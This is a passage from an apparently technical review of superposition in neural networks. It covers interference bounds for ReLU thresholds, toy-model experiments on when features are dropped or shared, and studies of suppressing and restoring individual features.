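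For directions of length 1 that fill the space evenly, the result is that the threshold finds exactly the right features with probability at least 1 − ε, provided that

k ≤ d × (1 / (8 ln(2n/ε)) − μ/6),

where k is the average number of active features and μ is the largest overlap, ignoring sign. If μ is much smaller than 1/ln n, the number of active features can be of order d/ln n.

The condition on μ limits what the theorem can guarantee. Among 100,000 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.2, which makes the right-hand side negative, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Even with the smallest μ that the Welch bound permits, it guarantees only about two active features at a failure rate of 1%. The calculation in the previous table suggests that a threshold can separate many more active features than this. The theorem's guarantee is weaker because Bernstein's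 inequality has to allow for a few unusually large overlaps, and the effect of this allowance becomes small only in much wider layers.

Vompa's bound is tighter because it uses the random choice of directions directly. For any fixed set of k active features with strengths of at most 1, all interference stays below t with probability at least 1 − ε if

d ≥ (2k / t²) ln(2n/ε).

With t = ½ and a failure rate of 1%, this guarantees 7 active features in the example, while the bell-curve estimate is 9. Vompa also tested the estimate in simulations with up to 24 active features, 4,096 features in total and 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each combination. The estimate was close to the measured failure rate when failures were rare, which is the range that matters for such a limit.

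A network can handle far fewer active features when it must recover their strengths accurately than when it only has to identify which ones are active. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that if every output must also be within δ of its true value, the first term in their limit is multiplied by δ². For δ = 0.1, this allows at most a hundredth as many active features at the same width.

### Guarantees for every input

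For a threshold to work on every on-off input with up to k active features, each feature must meet the condition from the pentagon: its lowest readout when present must exceed its highest when absent. Ivanitskiy and colleagues turn this into a test that a computer can run quickly. The highest readout of an absent feature is the sum of its k largest positive overlaps. The lowest readout of a present feature is ‖wᵢ‖² minus its k − 1 largest negative overlaps, ignoring their signs. A suitable bias exists exactly when, for every feature,

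(sum of the k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the k − 1 largest negative overlaps, ignoring sign) < ‖wᵢ‖².

The main example is an equiangular tight frame, a set of directions that fills the space evenly, with overlaps of the same size between every pair. One such frame has 50 directions in 25 dimensions, with overlaps of 1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, an absent feature reads at most 3/7 and a present one at least 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so a threshold of 4/7 always works. With four, an absent feature can read as high as 4/7 and a present one as low as 1 − 3/7 = 4/7, so no threshold can reliably separate the two.

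Yet Ivanitskiy and colleagues also give an example in which a threshold of 6/7 correctly separates six active features from the inactive ones. Each active feature's overlaps with the other five add up to at least 1/7, so its readout is at least 8/7, while no inactive feature has a readout above 6/7. The same threshold fails on many inputs with only two active features. If their overlap is −1/7, both have a readout of exactly 6/7, and the ReLU sets both to zero. The directions in this frame add up to zero, so each feature has a negative overlap with 28 of the other 49, and 700 of the 1,225 possible pairs fail this way. A limit of three therefore means that some inputs with four active features fail under any bias, although many larger sets can still succeed under a particular one.

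These failures are fairly common in such a small frame. With the threshold at 4/7 and four active features chosen at random, each active feature has an 18% chance of overlapping negatively with all three others, and the threshold then misses it. The gap between typical and worst cases is larger in wider layers.

For equiangular tight frames with more than d + 1 directions, the largest number of active features k that one threshold can always separate is about half of 1/μ. When n is much larger than d, this is close to √d/2. For random directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantee separation only up to a k of order √(d/ln n). In the example with d = 1,000 and n = 100,000, a typical feature's largest positive and negative overlaps are about 0.13 and −0.13. Five active features can raise its readout to about 0.65 when it is absent, and four others can lower its readout to about 0.48 when it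 is present. No single threshold therefore works for every input with five active features, although a threshold of 0.6 gives correct readings for almost every random input with 10 active features.

Reading each feature along a direction other than its own does not remove the square-root pattern, at least when the features' directions are random. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) calculate the exact worst-case limit for each feature when the readout may use any direction and any threshold. For random directions with twice as many features as dimensions, the worst feature's limit rose from 3.2 active features at d = 50 to 8.9 at d = 400, almost exactly in proportion to √d.

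### Linear, thresholded and sparse-optimisation readouts

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that this pattern is close to unavoidable. They first consider a purely linear readout that must recover the strength of all n features to within a fixed error ε whenever at most k are active. A width d of order k² ln n is enough. If every overlap is below ε/k, any k of them add up to less than ε, and random directions have overlaps that small once d is of order (k/ε)² ln n.

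No other arrangement can do much better, even with separate directions for storing and reading. To prove this, Garg and colleagues collect the responses of all n readouts to all n features in an n × n table. Since the information passes through d dimensions, the table has a rank of at most d, meaning that d of its rows determine all the others. When d is too small, the table cannot have large numbers on its diagonal and only tiny ones elsewhere, so any large enough group of features must contain a pair with interference above ε/k. By a theorem about graphs, such pairs are so common that some feature must have 2k interfering partners. At least k of these interfere with the same sign, and activating those k together pushes the error above ε. Preventing this requires a width of at least order (k²/ln k) × ln(n/k).

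The same argument applies to on-off features with a threshold. A ReLU either preserves the order of two readouts or makes them equal, so it can separate two inputs only if some threshold on the linear readout already separates them. Adding a bias and a ReLU therefore reduces the width needed in the worst case by at most a logarithmic factor.

This is consistent with the earlier claim that a ReLU makes superposition worthwhile, because the two rest on different measures of success. Shi and colleagues derive a limit on the variance that a linear readout can explain. If features are independent and vary equally, the best linear readout leaves, on average, at least (n − d)/n of a feature's variance unexplained, which is 99% in the example, however rare the features are. With 10 active features on average, a threshold at 0.5 that outputs 0 or 1 explains about 94% of the variance.

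Interference of 0.1 is small compared with a signal of 1. But if a feature is active on only one input in 10,000, its variance is 0.0001, and the mean squared interference of 0.01 is a hundred times larger. Thresholding removes this small interference on the many inputs where the feature is absent. In the worst cases that Garg and colleagues consider, the interference is as large as the signal, so thresholding doesn't help.

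A decoder that decodes all the features together can do far better than one that scores each separately. Basis pursuit, a standard method of sparse optimisation, finds the combination of feature values that produces the activation vector h with the smallest sum of absolute values. With a width of order k ln(n/k), it can exactly recover every input with up to k active features, including their strengths. This requires every small set of feature directions to behave almost like a perpendicular set, which is a stronger condition than small overlaps between pairs.

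Matching pursuit, a related method, shows where the advantage comes from. It finds the feature with the largest readout, subtracts that feature's contribution from h, and computes the readouts again. Each correct subtraction removes that feature's interference with the other readouts. If an inactive feature had a readout of 0.6 because of its overlaps with active features, its readout falls back towards zero as those features are subtracted. A single threshold is applied to the initial readouts, before any interference has been removed.

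| Readout | Inputs on which it must succeed | What it must recover | Width needed, up to constant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map or threshold | Typical inputs, random directions | Which features are active | k ln n |
| One linear map | Every input with k active features | Strengths within a fixed error | Nearly k² |
| Linear map with a threshold | Every on-off input with k active features | Which features are active | Nearly k² |
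| Sparse optimisation | Every input with k active features | Exact strengths | k ln(n/k) |

These results do not conflict, because each bound depends on the type of decoder, the inputs it must handle and the error allowed, as Shi and colleagues explain. With a threshold, the number of dimensions required grows roughly in proportion to k for typical inputs and to k² in the worst case. For n = 100,000 and k = 10, the rule of thumb for typical inputs gives about 920 dimensions, while Garg and colleagues' construction, which works for every input, uses about 18,400. For k = 100, the figures are about 9,200 and 1.8 million. With sparse optimisation instead of a threshold, the worst-case requirement grows roughly linearly with k.

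This distinction matters for sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to read features from real models. A standard sparse autoencoder encodes activations with one linear map followed by a nonlinear step, so Vompa argues that it has the limits of a single threshold. Vompa compared it with encoders that refine their estimate in several steps. In the language model Qwen3-4B, replacing the original activations with the standard autoencoder's reconstructions increased prediction loss by 0.100. The increase was only 0.041 with 32 steps of matching pursuit, but 0.132 with another method, which revises all its estimates at each of 16 steps. On a vision model, both methods beat the standard encoder. Extra steps can recover information that one step loses, but the benefit depends on the method and on how feature strengths vary. A single layer cannot run these procedures, although several layers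 in sequence might do something similar.

### What the estimates assume

The estimate √(k/d) assumes that features activate independently of one another and of how their directions overlap. Suppose 20 features always occur together and each overlaps by +0.03 with the same inactive feature. Together they add 0.6 to its readout, while 20 independent features typically add or subtract about 0.14. Correlations also make the number of active features vary more between inputs, and the inputs with the most active features cause most of the errors.

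Most of the calculations also give every active feature a strength of 1. The variance of the interference depends on squared strengths, so one feature of strength 5 adds as much variance as 25 features of strength 1. Weak features are harder to detect because they need a lower threshold. For a feature of strength 0.5, a threshold halfway between zero and that strength is only 0.25, which reduces the rule-of-thumb limit in the example from about 11 active features to about 3. If strengths can be arbitrarily close to zero, no threshold recovers every active feature.

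Support recovery is also a stricter goal than the one toy models are trained for. Guo and colleagues calculated a bias for 10,000 features that is about 2.4 standard deviations below zero. If the interference follows a bell curve, that bias leaves about 80 inactive features above the threshold, more than the 50 active ones. The squared error penalizes them only lightly because most of their outputs are small. Training therefore need not stop at the density where support recovery first fails, and it can also select which features to keep.

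The last assumption is that directions are random or evenly spread. Borobia and colleagues tested it on 40 published sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the weights of a language model. They compared each set with a random one that had the same number of directions and the same width. For each, they found how many active features it took to meet a condition that guarantees there is at least one feature no linear readout with a threshold can read. The learned sets all met this condition at between 13 and 45 active features, which was 4 to 40 fewer than for their random counterparts.

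Sparse autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of one model produced directions that were almost as even as random ones. This suggests that, at least in that model, the unevenness comes from what the model has learned. The comparison concerns the worst feature on the worst input, so it does not measure how often errors occur on ordinary text. But it means that limits calculated for random directions can be too optimistic for the directions researchers find in trained models.

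## What trained toy models do as inputs become denser

The estimates so far assume a fixed set of features and calculate how many can be active before a threshold fails. But if too many features are active at once, a model can learn during training to represent fewer of them, which reduces interference for the rest. To see when this happens, researchers train a separate toy model at each of several input densities.

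### From shared dimensions to dedicated ones

Elhage and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind. In one, a model had 5 dimensions for 20 features, and each feature was 70% as important as the one before it. When features were very rarely active, they all shared dimensions. Some overlaps were positive, and the model used negative biases to filter them. At higher densities, the most important features had their own dimensions, and the model represented others in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When every feature was always active, the model represented only the five most important features, at right angles to each other, as a linear model would.

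When inputs are dense, the biases no longer filter interference. Features at right angles do not interfere, so the model sets their biases to zero. It sets the bias for each dropped feature to that feature's average value. For a feature that is always active, with a strength uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a constant output of 0.5 gives a mean squared error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for an output of 0.

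Elhage and colleagues also drew phase diagrams, which show the arrangement a model learns for each combination of settings. The simplest has two features and one dimension. The model can give the whole dimension to either feature, or store both in opposite directions. Suppose the first feature has importance 1, the second has importance I of at most 1, and each is active with probability p at a strength between 0 and 1. If the model drops the second feature and outputs its average, the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If the two share the dimension, with directions of length 1 and no bias, errors occur only when both are active. Each output is then wrong by the strength of the weaker feature, and the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is therefore better when

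p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

For equally important features, the limit is p = 4/7. This is higher than the limit of 1/3 for on-off features, because the weaker of two varying strengths is often small. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, the limit falls to 0.16. The best arrangement changes abruptly at the limit, as it did in the models Elhage and colleagues trained.

In a larger experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the number of dimensions per represented feature stayed close to ½ over a wide range of densities, where the model stored features in opposite pairs, and close to 1 when inputs were dense, rather than rising smoothly. Individual features also clustered at other fractions, such as 2/5 for pentagons and 2/3 for triangles. Doubling the width doubled the number of features the model learned, while adding more features to the data made little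 difference once they far outnumbered the dimensions. For a given p, each dimension could therefore hold a certain number of features, and the model dropped the rest.

### Identical features, treated differently

Guo and colleagues looked for a similar change in much larger models, with 10,000 equally important and equally common features, of which an average of 50 were active in each input (p = 0.005). Their main experiment varied only the width. They trained each model for 30,000 steps on newly generated inputs, and the results barely changed when they repeated several settings with ten different random starts.

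In narrow models, the features split into two groups, even though nothing in the data distinguished them. The directions of the represented features had nearly equal lengths of around 1, while those of the dropped features had all shrunk almost to zero. The biases also took one value in each group. As the width increased, the represented group grew until it included every feature, and the lengths and biases each formed a single cluster. Guo and colleagues call the state with two groups partial representation, the state with one group full representation, and the width at which the groups merge the critical width. With 50 active features, the trained models represented every feature at widths of about 350 and above.

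Partial representation still involves superposition, since the model represented more features than it had dimensions at every width tested. The number of features per dimension peaked at close to 30, near the critical width.

Unlike in the earlier experiments, training usually left the biases of dropped features negative, although the best bias would have been the features' average value, 0.005. Once a dropped feature's bias is below zero, the feature's output is always zero and small changes to the bias have no effect on the loss, so training does not move it. Outputting 0 instead of 0.005 raises the error on a dropped feature by only about 0.4%.

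### The cost of keeping a feature

The critical width follows from comparing the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of representing it.

A dropped feature adds its squared strength to the loss whenever it is active. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average square is 4/3, so a dropped feature that is active with probability p adds about 4p/3 to the loss on average. This amount does not depend on the width or on the other features.

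A represented feature suffers from interference. By the earlier formula, its variance is σ² = (4/3)(k/d) if the model represents all n features and n is much larger than d. Let the bias be −βσ, so that β is the number of standard deviations that the filter subtracts. When σ is small compared with the signal, the cost of representing the feature is approximately

σ² × [G(β) + p(1 + β²/4)].

G(β) is the average squared leakage when the feature is inactive, in units of σ². It is ½ with no bias and shrinks very quickly as β grows. The other part applies only when the feature is active. The 1 is the interference on the feature's value, and β²/4 is the error left after a longer direction makes up for part of what the bias subtracts.

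The best β balances the leakage against the distortion, which makes the leakage roughly as rare as the feature itself. The leakage falls approximately as e^(−β²/2), so this requires β² to be about 2 ln(1/p). Since p = k/n, the best bias in very large models is

b ≈ −σ √(2 ln(n/k)).

The bias therefore grows in proportion to the interference, and for the same interference it is stronger when features are rarer. With 50 of 10,000 features active, this formula gives a bias of 3.3 standard deviations. Minimising the loss directly gives 2.4, as mentioned earlier, so the model approaches the formula only slowly as features become rarer. At 2.4, the expression in brackets is about 0.014, compared with 0.505 when there is no bias, so the filter reduces the loss from representing a feature about 36-fold.

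With the large-model value of β, the cost of representing a feature is about (2p/3)(k/d) ln(n/k). This equals the cost of dropping it when d is ½ k ln(n/k). However, each represented feature also adds interference to all the others, and this doubles the cost of adding one more. The critical width is therefore about

d* ≈ k ln(n/k).

For 50 active features out of 10,000, the formula gives a critical width of 265, somewhat below the 350 or so in the trained models. The formula assumes that interference is small compared with the signal, which is no longer true near the critical width. Its constant factor is also unreliable. In the general version, the factor depends on how much strengths vary and falls to zero if all active features have the same strength, but in the experiments the critical width rose as strengths became more similar. The predicted growth with k is better supported. When Guo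 and colleagues divided the measured critical widths by k ln(n/k), the results for different values of k matched.

Below the critical width, the same calculation predicts that the model keeps a fraction d/d* of the features. The table applies this calculation to a layer of width 265 with 10,000 features. The squared error is summed over all features for an average input.

| Average k | Features kept | Kept features active | Squared error | Squared error if all features are dropped |
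|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10,000 | 25 | 9 | 33 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 50 | 33 | 67 |
| 100 | 5,750 | 58 | 95 | 133 |
| 200 | 3,390 | 68 | 222 | 267 |

Between the second row and the last, the number of active features quadruples, but the number that the filter must handle rises only from 50 to 68. This is because the model drops two-thirds of its features, and the dropped features no longer interfere with anything. So a model trained on dense inputs mostly drops features instead of keeping them all and relying on a filter that fails.

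The trained model tolerates a poor filter before it starts dropping features. At a width of 350 with 50 active features, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.43, while the average active feature has a strength of 1. The earlier rule for identifying on-off features with one threshold would require a width of about 2,500 for the same n and k. Guo and colleagues point out that their critical width has a similar form to the limit Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved for support recovery, but the two can be far apart at practical sizes. Between these widths, the trained model keeps every feature and accepts many small false outputs, because they add less to the loss than dropping features would.

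### How the loss grows

The table also shows how the loss depends on density. From 25 to 50 active features, the squared error grows about 3.5-fold. From 100 to 200 it grows only about 2.3-fold, and at still higher densities it would approach a simple doubling. Guo and colleagues found the same two patterns in trained models. Far above the critical width, the total squared error per input is approximately

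(2/3) × (k²/d) × ln(n/k).

The loss grows roughly as the square of k and falls as 1/d. One factor of k comes from the number of active features that receive interference, and the other from the number that cause it. Far below the critical width, nearly all of the loss comes from dropped features. The loss there is close to 4k/3 and depends only weakly on the width.

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger had already derived similar limits in *The Persian Rug* (2024) for a version of the toy model that uses separate matrices for storing and reading. Their large trained models processed every feature in almost the same way. One model with 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, multiplied each feature's strength by about 1.29 and then subtracted 0.18. Without interference, it would turn a strength of 1 into 1.11 and any strength below 0.14 into 0.

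Only such averages matter, so the exact directions make little difference. Cowsik and colleagues built a set of weights from a regular pattern of +1s and −1s and tuned only the scale and the bias. The resulting loss closely matched that of trained models. Guo and colleagues kept random directions fixed and trained only one shared length and one shared bias. The loss followed the same trend with width as in the full model.

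Training the directions does help the filter a little. When Guo and colleagues trained the directions but forced them to have equal lengths, the interference in wider models had fewer large positive values than a bell curve with the same variance, so less of it passed the threshold. This effect is a weaker form of the preference for negative overlaps in small models, and it disappears as n/d becomes very large.

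A different filter would not remove most of the remaining error. Cowsik and colleagues considered replacing the ReLU with any other function applied separately to each readout, or with a rule that keeps some readouts and discards the rest. The loss still grows with density in the same way, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. They conclude that the main difficulty is estimating the strengths of the features that are present, rather than deciding which ones are present, because the interference on an active feature remains after the threshold.

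The loss formula supports this for 10,000 features with 50 active. About an eighth of the loss comes from false positives, which are inactive features that pass the threshold, just over a third from interference on active features, and half from the distortion caused by the bias. A filter that restored every feature above the threshold to full strength could reduce the distortion, but it would also make each false positive larger.

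Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested the dependence on width under different conditions. They added a training term that either pushed all directions towards length 1, so that the model kept every feature, or shrank them, so that it kept only about as many features as it had dimensions. Their largest models had 10,240 features, with one active on average, and widths from 8 to 1,024.

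When the model kept every feature, the loss fell approximately as 1/d, whether feature frequencies declined exponentially, as a power law or in a straight line (the fitted exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 respectively). This matches the average squared overlap between features, which is also about 1/d. When the model dropped features, the loss was close to the combined frequency of the dropped features times their average squared strength, so it depended on how many rare features the data contained. Liu and colleagues also fitted the losses of four families of language models and found an exponent of 0.91, but they note that the wider models are also deeper, which could contribute to the trend.

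The two studies disagree about how the loss grows with density. With 1,000 features and 63 dimensions, Liu and colleagues raised the average number of active features from 1 to about 7.5 and found that the loss grew roughly in proportion to this number, whereas the formula for full representation predicts a 40-fold increase. Neither study isolates the reason, but their inputs were very different. Feature frequencies in Liu and colleagues' test fell as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so at the highest density the most common feature was active on every input. The number of active features was also too small for a bell curve to describe the interference well. Quadratic growth is therefore best supported for large models with many active features of similar frequency.

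### Features that are not equally useful

How often a feature occurs relative to the others affects whether the model drops it. Elhage and colleagues varied the frequency of one feature in a pentagon while keeping the other four the same. When the feature became more common, the others moved away from it. When it became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the model dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

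The large models of Guo and colleagues also gave directions to common features first. When frequencies were more unequal, the models needed more width to represent every feature, because the last features to be included were rarer and therefore less useful to represent, but the total loss was lower. Common features got more room, so they received less interference and needed less filtering. Their biases were closer to zero and their directions were slightly shorter. In the models of Liu and colleagues, common features had longer directions, so the effect on length seems to depend on how the model is trained. When frequencies fell very steeply with rank, lengths varied continuously from one feature to the next, with no clear line between represented and dropped features.

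Differences in importance can also make a model drop features when density alone would not. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the toy-model experiments with 32 features in 8 dimensions. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs and had 90% of the importance of the one before it. The model represented 22 features well and dropped the 10 least important, each of which had at most about a tenth of the first feature's importance. An average of only 1.6 features were active at once, and for equally important features k ln(n/k) would be about 5, less than the 8 dimensions available. The formula is not meant for such small models, but it suggests that the dropped features' low importance mattered more than crowding.

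Bal also trained models with equally important features and 20 dimensions. With 160 features, each active on 1% of inputs, every feature had a substantial direction that overlapped slightly with many others. Bal calls this "diffuse sharing" and leaves open whether earlier work had described it. Diffuse sharing looks like a small-scale example of full representation, since k ln(n/k) is about 7, well below the width of 20.

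When the same 160 features were active on at least 70% of inputs, the model behaved like a linear one. Bal scored all 160 as having their own dimension, which is impossible in a layer with 20 dimensions. The score omits a normalisation that Elhage and colleagues used, so even a feature whose vector has almost no length can receive the top value.

Short training can create a similar confusion when features are rarely active. In a control experiment, the model had 20 dimensions for 20 features, so superposition was unnecessary. When each feature was active on 1% of inputs, about 82% of the features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features appear in few training examples, so their directions take longer to settle. A phase diagram drawn too early can therefore show superposition that would disappear with more training.

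### Crowded inputs after training

In all these experiments, each model is tested at the density it was trained for. A trained network cannot drop features when an input has unusually many active, but such inputs are rare in the toy models. When features are independent and an average of 50 are active, about 95% of inputs have between 36 and 64 active. Guo and colleagues partly relaxed this limit by making the number of active features vary more while keeping its average at 20. The critical width increased, and above it the loss rose roughly in line with the variance of the number of active features. Which features tend to occur together still made no difference in this test, although in real data it can determine whether interference is harmful.

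The toy models also have only one layer, whereas in a deeper network the next layer would receive all the small false outputs as inputs. Using a fourth-power loss instead of squared error can also change whether keeping a feature is worthwhile, because it puts much more weight on large mistakes relative to small ones.

The architecture can also change the result. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) compares ordinary toy models with models that send each input to only some of several smaller networks, called experts. With two features and one dimension, the ordinary model dropped the second feature when inputs were dense and switched abruptly between arrangements, as in the original phase diagram. As the number of experts increased, the abrupt changes disappeared, and individual experts represented their features with less overlap.

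## What happens when overlapping features are active together

In the toy models described so far, strongly overlapping features are rarely active together, so average results contain little information about what happens when they are. Researchers can test these cases directly by keeping a network's feature directions fixed and choosing which features to switch on.

### Two features in opposite directions

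*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies small networks that store 16 features in 4 dimensions. Each feature is independently active with probability 0.1, at a strength between 0.2 and 1. Two features, A and B, have exactly opposite directions, and the other 14 start with random directions. The networks use separate matrices for storing and reading features. In the main experiments, the storage matrix is fixed, so training changes only the readouts and their biases.

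Samanta and colleagues tested whether a network that no longer outputs a feature has lost the information about it. They first trained 100 of these networks to reconstruct all the features, then continued training with a penalty on B's output. Under this penalty, the optimal change would have been to shrink B's output to 1/17 of its size, but training often pushed B's readout so far below the threshold that the output was almost always zero.

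Detection was measured with AUROC, the probability that a random input containing B produces a higher output for B than a random input without it, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. After suppression, the average AUROC was 0.505. Restoring one number, B's bias, to its value before suppression raised the average to 0.815.

The restored output still detected only 35.5% of the inputs with B, using a cut-off that let through about 1% of the inputs without B. Its mean squared error on inputs with B was 0.223, compared with 0.397 while B was suppressed.

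The bias has this effect because it moves the threshold without changing the order of the readouts. In all 100 networks, B's presence still raised B's readout, but not above the threshold. In a separate group of 30 networks, restoring only the bias gave an AUROC of 0.820, while restoring only the weights gave 0.557. Restoring both returned the AUROC to its original 0.853, as it must when the stored representation has not changed.

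A larger output does not necessarily mean better detection. Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which turns negative readouts into positive outputs. After suppression, the readout is slightly below zero when only B is active and further below zero when only A is active, because A points in the opposite direction, so the absolute value gives A the larger output. In all 100 networks, this change ranked every pair of B-only and A-only inputs in the wrong order.

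### When both are present

With the bias restored, the AUROC for B alone against A alone is 0.946. B alone can never produce a lower output than A alone in these networks, so the AUROC is below 1 only because of ties in which both outputs are zero. This implies that about 11% of the inputs with B alone fall below the threshold, presumably those where B is weak. When other features are active in the background, the AUROC falls to 0.840, because their interference sometimes suppresses the output when B is present and sometimes produces one when B is absent.

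The results are worst when A and B are both present. The mean squared error for B is then 0.375, not much better than the 0.413 from always outputting zero.

Much of this error is unavoidable. If w is B's direction, then A's direction is −w, and together they contribute

w × (x_B − x_A)

to the activation vector, where x_A and x_B are their strengths. Only the difference matters. Raising both strengths by the same amount changes nothing, so A at 0.3 with B absent gives the same vector as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3. This is a collision, and no readout can give the right value of B in both cases.

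Even a filter that perfectly recovered the difference between the two features' strengths would make large errors. It would output x_B − x_A when B is stronger and zero when A is stronger, so its error for B would always equal the strength of the weaker feature. For strengths spread evenly between 0.2 and 1, the mean squared error would be 0.253. The restored networks do worse because their readouts are also imperfect.

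When the features are independent, A and B are both present on only 1% of inputs, so the problem barely affects test results on ordinary inputs. Samanta and colleagues repeated the experiment with less strongly opposed pairs. The table gives the cosine between the two directions in each pair, which is their overlap after scaling both to length 1. The AUROC values come from 100 networks per row and the errors from 30.

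| Cosine between A and B | AUROC on ordinary inputs, bias restored | Mean squared error for B when A and B are both present |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.815 | 0.378 |
| −0.5 | 0.811 | 0.309 |
| 0 | 0.811 | 0.246 |

Detection on ordinary inputs is almost the same in all three cases, but when both features are present, the error is about 50% higher for opposite directions than for perpendicular ones. Individual networks varied a lot in the last two rows. When only A and B are active and their directions are not parallel, the activation vector determines both strengths exactly, so the remaining error comes from the readout.

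### Smooth activations, extra layers and changing directions

With a GELU in place of the ReLU, suppression barely affected detection. B's typical output fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUROC fell only from 0.853 to 0.851. A GELU has no sharp cut-off at zero, so B's output, though tiny, was still usually higher when B was present than when it was absent. Restoring the bias raised the typical output to 0.039 but did not improve the AUROC. A small output from a GELU is therefore poor evidence that the network can no longer detect a feature.

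Adding a second ReLU layer, a trainable four-dimensional layer between the stored features and the final readout, had the opposite effect. Detection fell from 0.787 to 0.509 after suppression. Restoring B's final bias raised it only to 0.538, and restoring B's final weights as well raised it to 0.688. Although the first layer's directions had not changed, the middle layer had, so the old readout no longer matched the middle layer's output.

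Bias restoration also failed when the storage matrix could change during suppression. When the matrix was trained at the same learning rate as the readouts, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501.

B's interference with the other outputs could also have caused this shrinkage, even without the penalty on B. Starting from suppressed networks, Samanta and colleagues trained only the other 15 outputs. The length of B's direction fell to 0.0025 when B still appeared in the inputs, but stayed at 0.2 when they always set B to zero. B occurs independently of the other features, so its interference can only add error to their outputs, and shrinking its direction removes that error. The same pressure leads crowded toy models to drop features.

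Some information about B remained even then, but it was fragile. A flexible classifier built from decision trees detected B with an AUROC of 0.718, while a linear classifier did little better than chance. Adding noise equal to 10% of the activation vector's original typical size reduced the tree classifier's AUROC to 0.506, which is near chance.

### When interference helps

A and B are independent, so each can only interfere with the other's readout. Features that tend to occur together can instead raise each other's readouts when both are present. For example, if two features always occur together at equal strength, one dimension can hold both, with each direction equal to 1/√2. At strength 1, each feature contributes ½ to its own readout and ½ to the other's, so both correctly read 1. If one of them ever occurred alone, both would read ½, and the activation vector would not show which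 one was present.

Prieto and colleagues give a general version of this argument for linear models. Suppose the variations in n features follow so few independent patterns that d dimensions can hold them all. After subtracting averages, the best linear model reconstructs every input exactly, and the interference on feature i is

Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) xᵢ, with the sum running over every j other than i.

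If a feature's direction has a squared length of 0.3, the feature supplies 30% of its own readout and the other features supply the remaining 70%. The squared lengths of such directions add up to d, the number of dimensions. A filter that has to recover each feature separately needs directions with lengths near 1, so their squared lengths add up to about n, the number of features. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the shorter directions.

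Real text only partly fits these conditions, so the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on word lists use both methods. When "Christmas" is the only word in the input, the network's output for that word is about 0.2 instead of 1. Words such as "December" and "Day" raise this output when they are also in the input. In 81% of the validation examples that contain "Christmas", interference moves the output closer to 1.

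The same words often appear without "Christmas". The ReLU and a negative bias then prevent a false positive, but the bias also weakens the output for "Christmas" when it appears in an unusual context. The trade-off is more extreme for "mbar", a unit of air pressure. Interference from words such as "barometric" helps the network reconstruct "mbar" in every validation example that contains it, and without such words the network does not reconstruct it at all.

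Activating more features can also reduce interference. The directions for the twelve months form a circle, with "December" on the side nearest to "Christmas". If an input contains all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel.

Most words still need a nonlinear decoder. Prieto and colleagues counted a word as readable if a decoder explained at least half of its variance. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could read the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one.

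Feature directions can align even when the features are independent. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath for two features sharing one dimension in a model without a bias. If both features are important and often active, the best directions can point the same way. Suppose both are always active, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1. Aligned directions make each output the average of the two strengths, which gives a total squared error of 1/12. Opposite directions give an error of 1/3, as does dropping one feature.

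### New combinations of familiar features

Helpful interference depends on features continuing to occur together as they did in training. Prieto and colleagues note that when these correlations change, the interference matches the signal less well. A brief search found no study that tests how well a filter trained on sparse inputs works on denser ones.

The closest experiment changes which features occur together but not how many. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compressed synthetic features with a fixed random matrix and trained several decoders on the result. In the training data, a target feature occurred only alongside features from the first half of the feature list. In the test data, it was always active, but only alongside features from the second half. The task was to predict whether the target feature's strength was above 0.5, so guessing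 would be right about half the time.

A linear classifier trained on the activation vectors was right on 83% of the test inputs. In experiments with up to 500 features, sparse coding reached 92% with directions learned from the data. It reached about 97% with the true directions, so most of the necessary information was still in the vectors.

Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear classifier. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced their one-step encoder with an iterative search, but this did not help much because the learned directions were inaccurate. With thousands of features, sparse coding also failed to learn good directions. These results show that a decoder can have trouble with an unfamiliar combination even when k stays the same. They do not show how a network's own ReLU filter would handle new combinations, because these decoders are tools for reading a representation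 from outside the network.

### Does the ReLU turn interference into a steady drift?

In *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, Zhou (2026) argues that a ReLU can make interference worse as features combine. The paper concerns steering, in which researchers add feature directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Adding several directions at once often has unwanted effects, which Zhou attributes to a "ratchet".

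If the interference on an inactive feature is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, positive and negative errors average out in a linear network. A ReLU sets the negative errors to zero and keeps the positive ones, so its average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.40σ.

Zhou then combines two groups of active features. If their contributions to the activation vector are u and v, the variance of the interference on a feature with a random direction is

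σ² = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2u · v) / d.

If the groups overlap positively, the last term is positive and the drift is larger. According to Zhou, the drift accumulates as more features combine until, at a critical density, the network cannot activate the intended features without also activating others.

The first step and this formula for the variance are correct, but Zhou then replaces the last term with one that is too large by a factor of about √d, which is 64 for the model in the experiments. Random variation in u · v lowers the average drift, because the drift is proportional to a square root, which rises more and more slowly. Zhou concludes that it raises the average, because the paper drops a minus sign from its second derivative.

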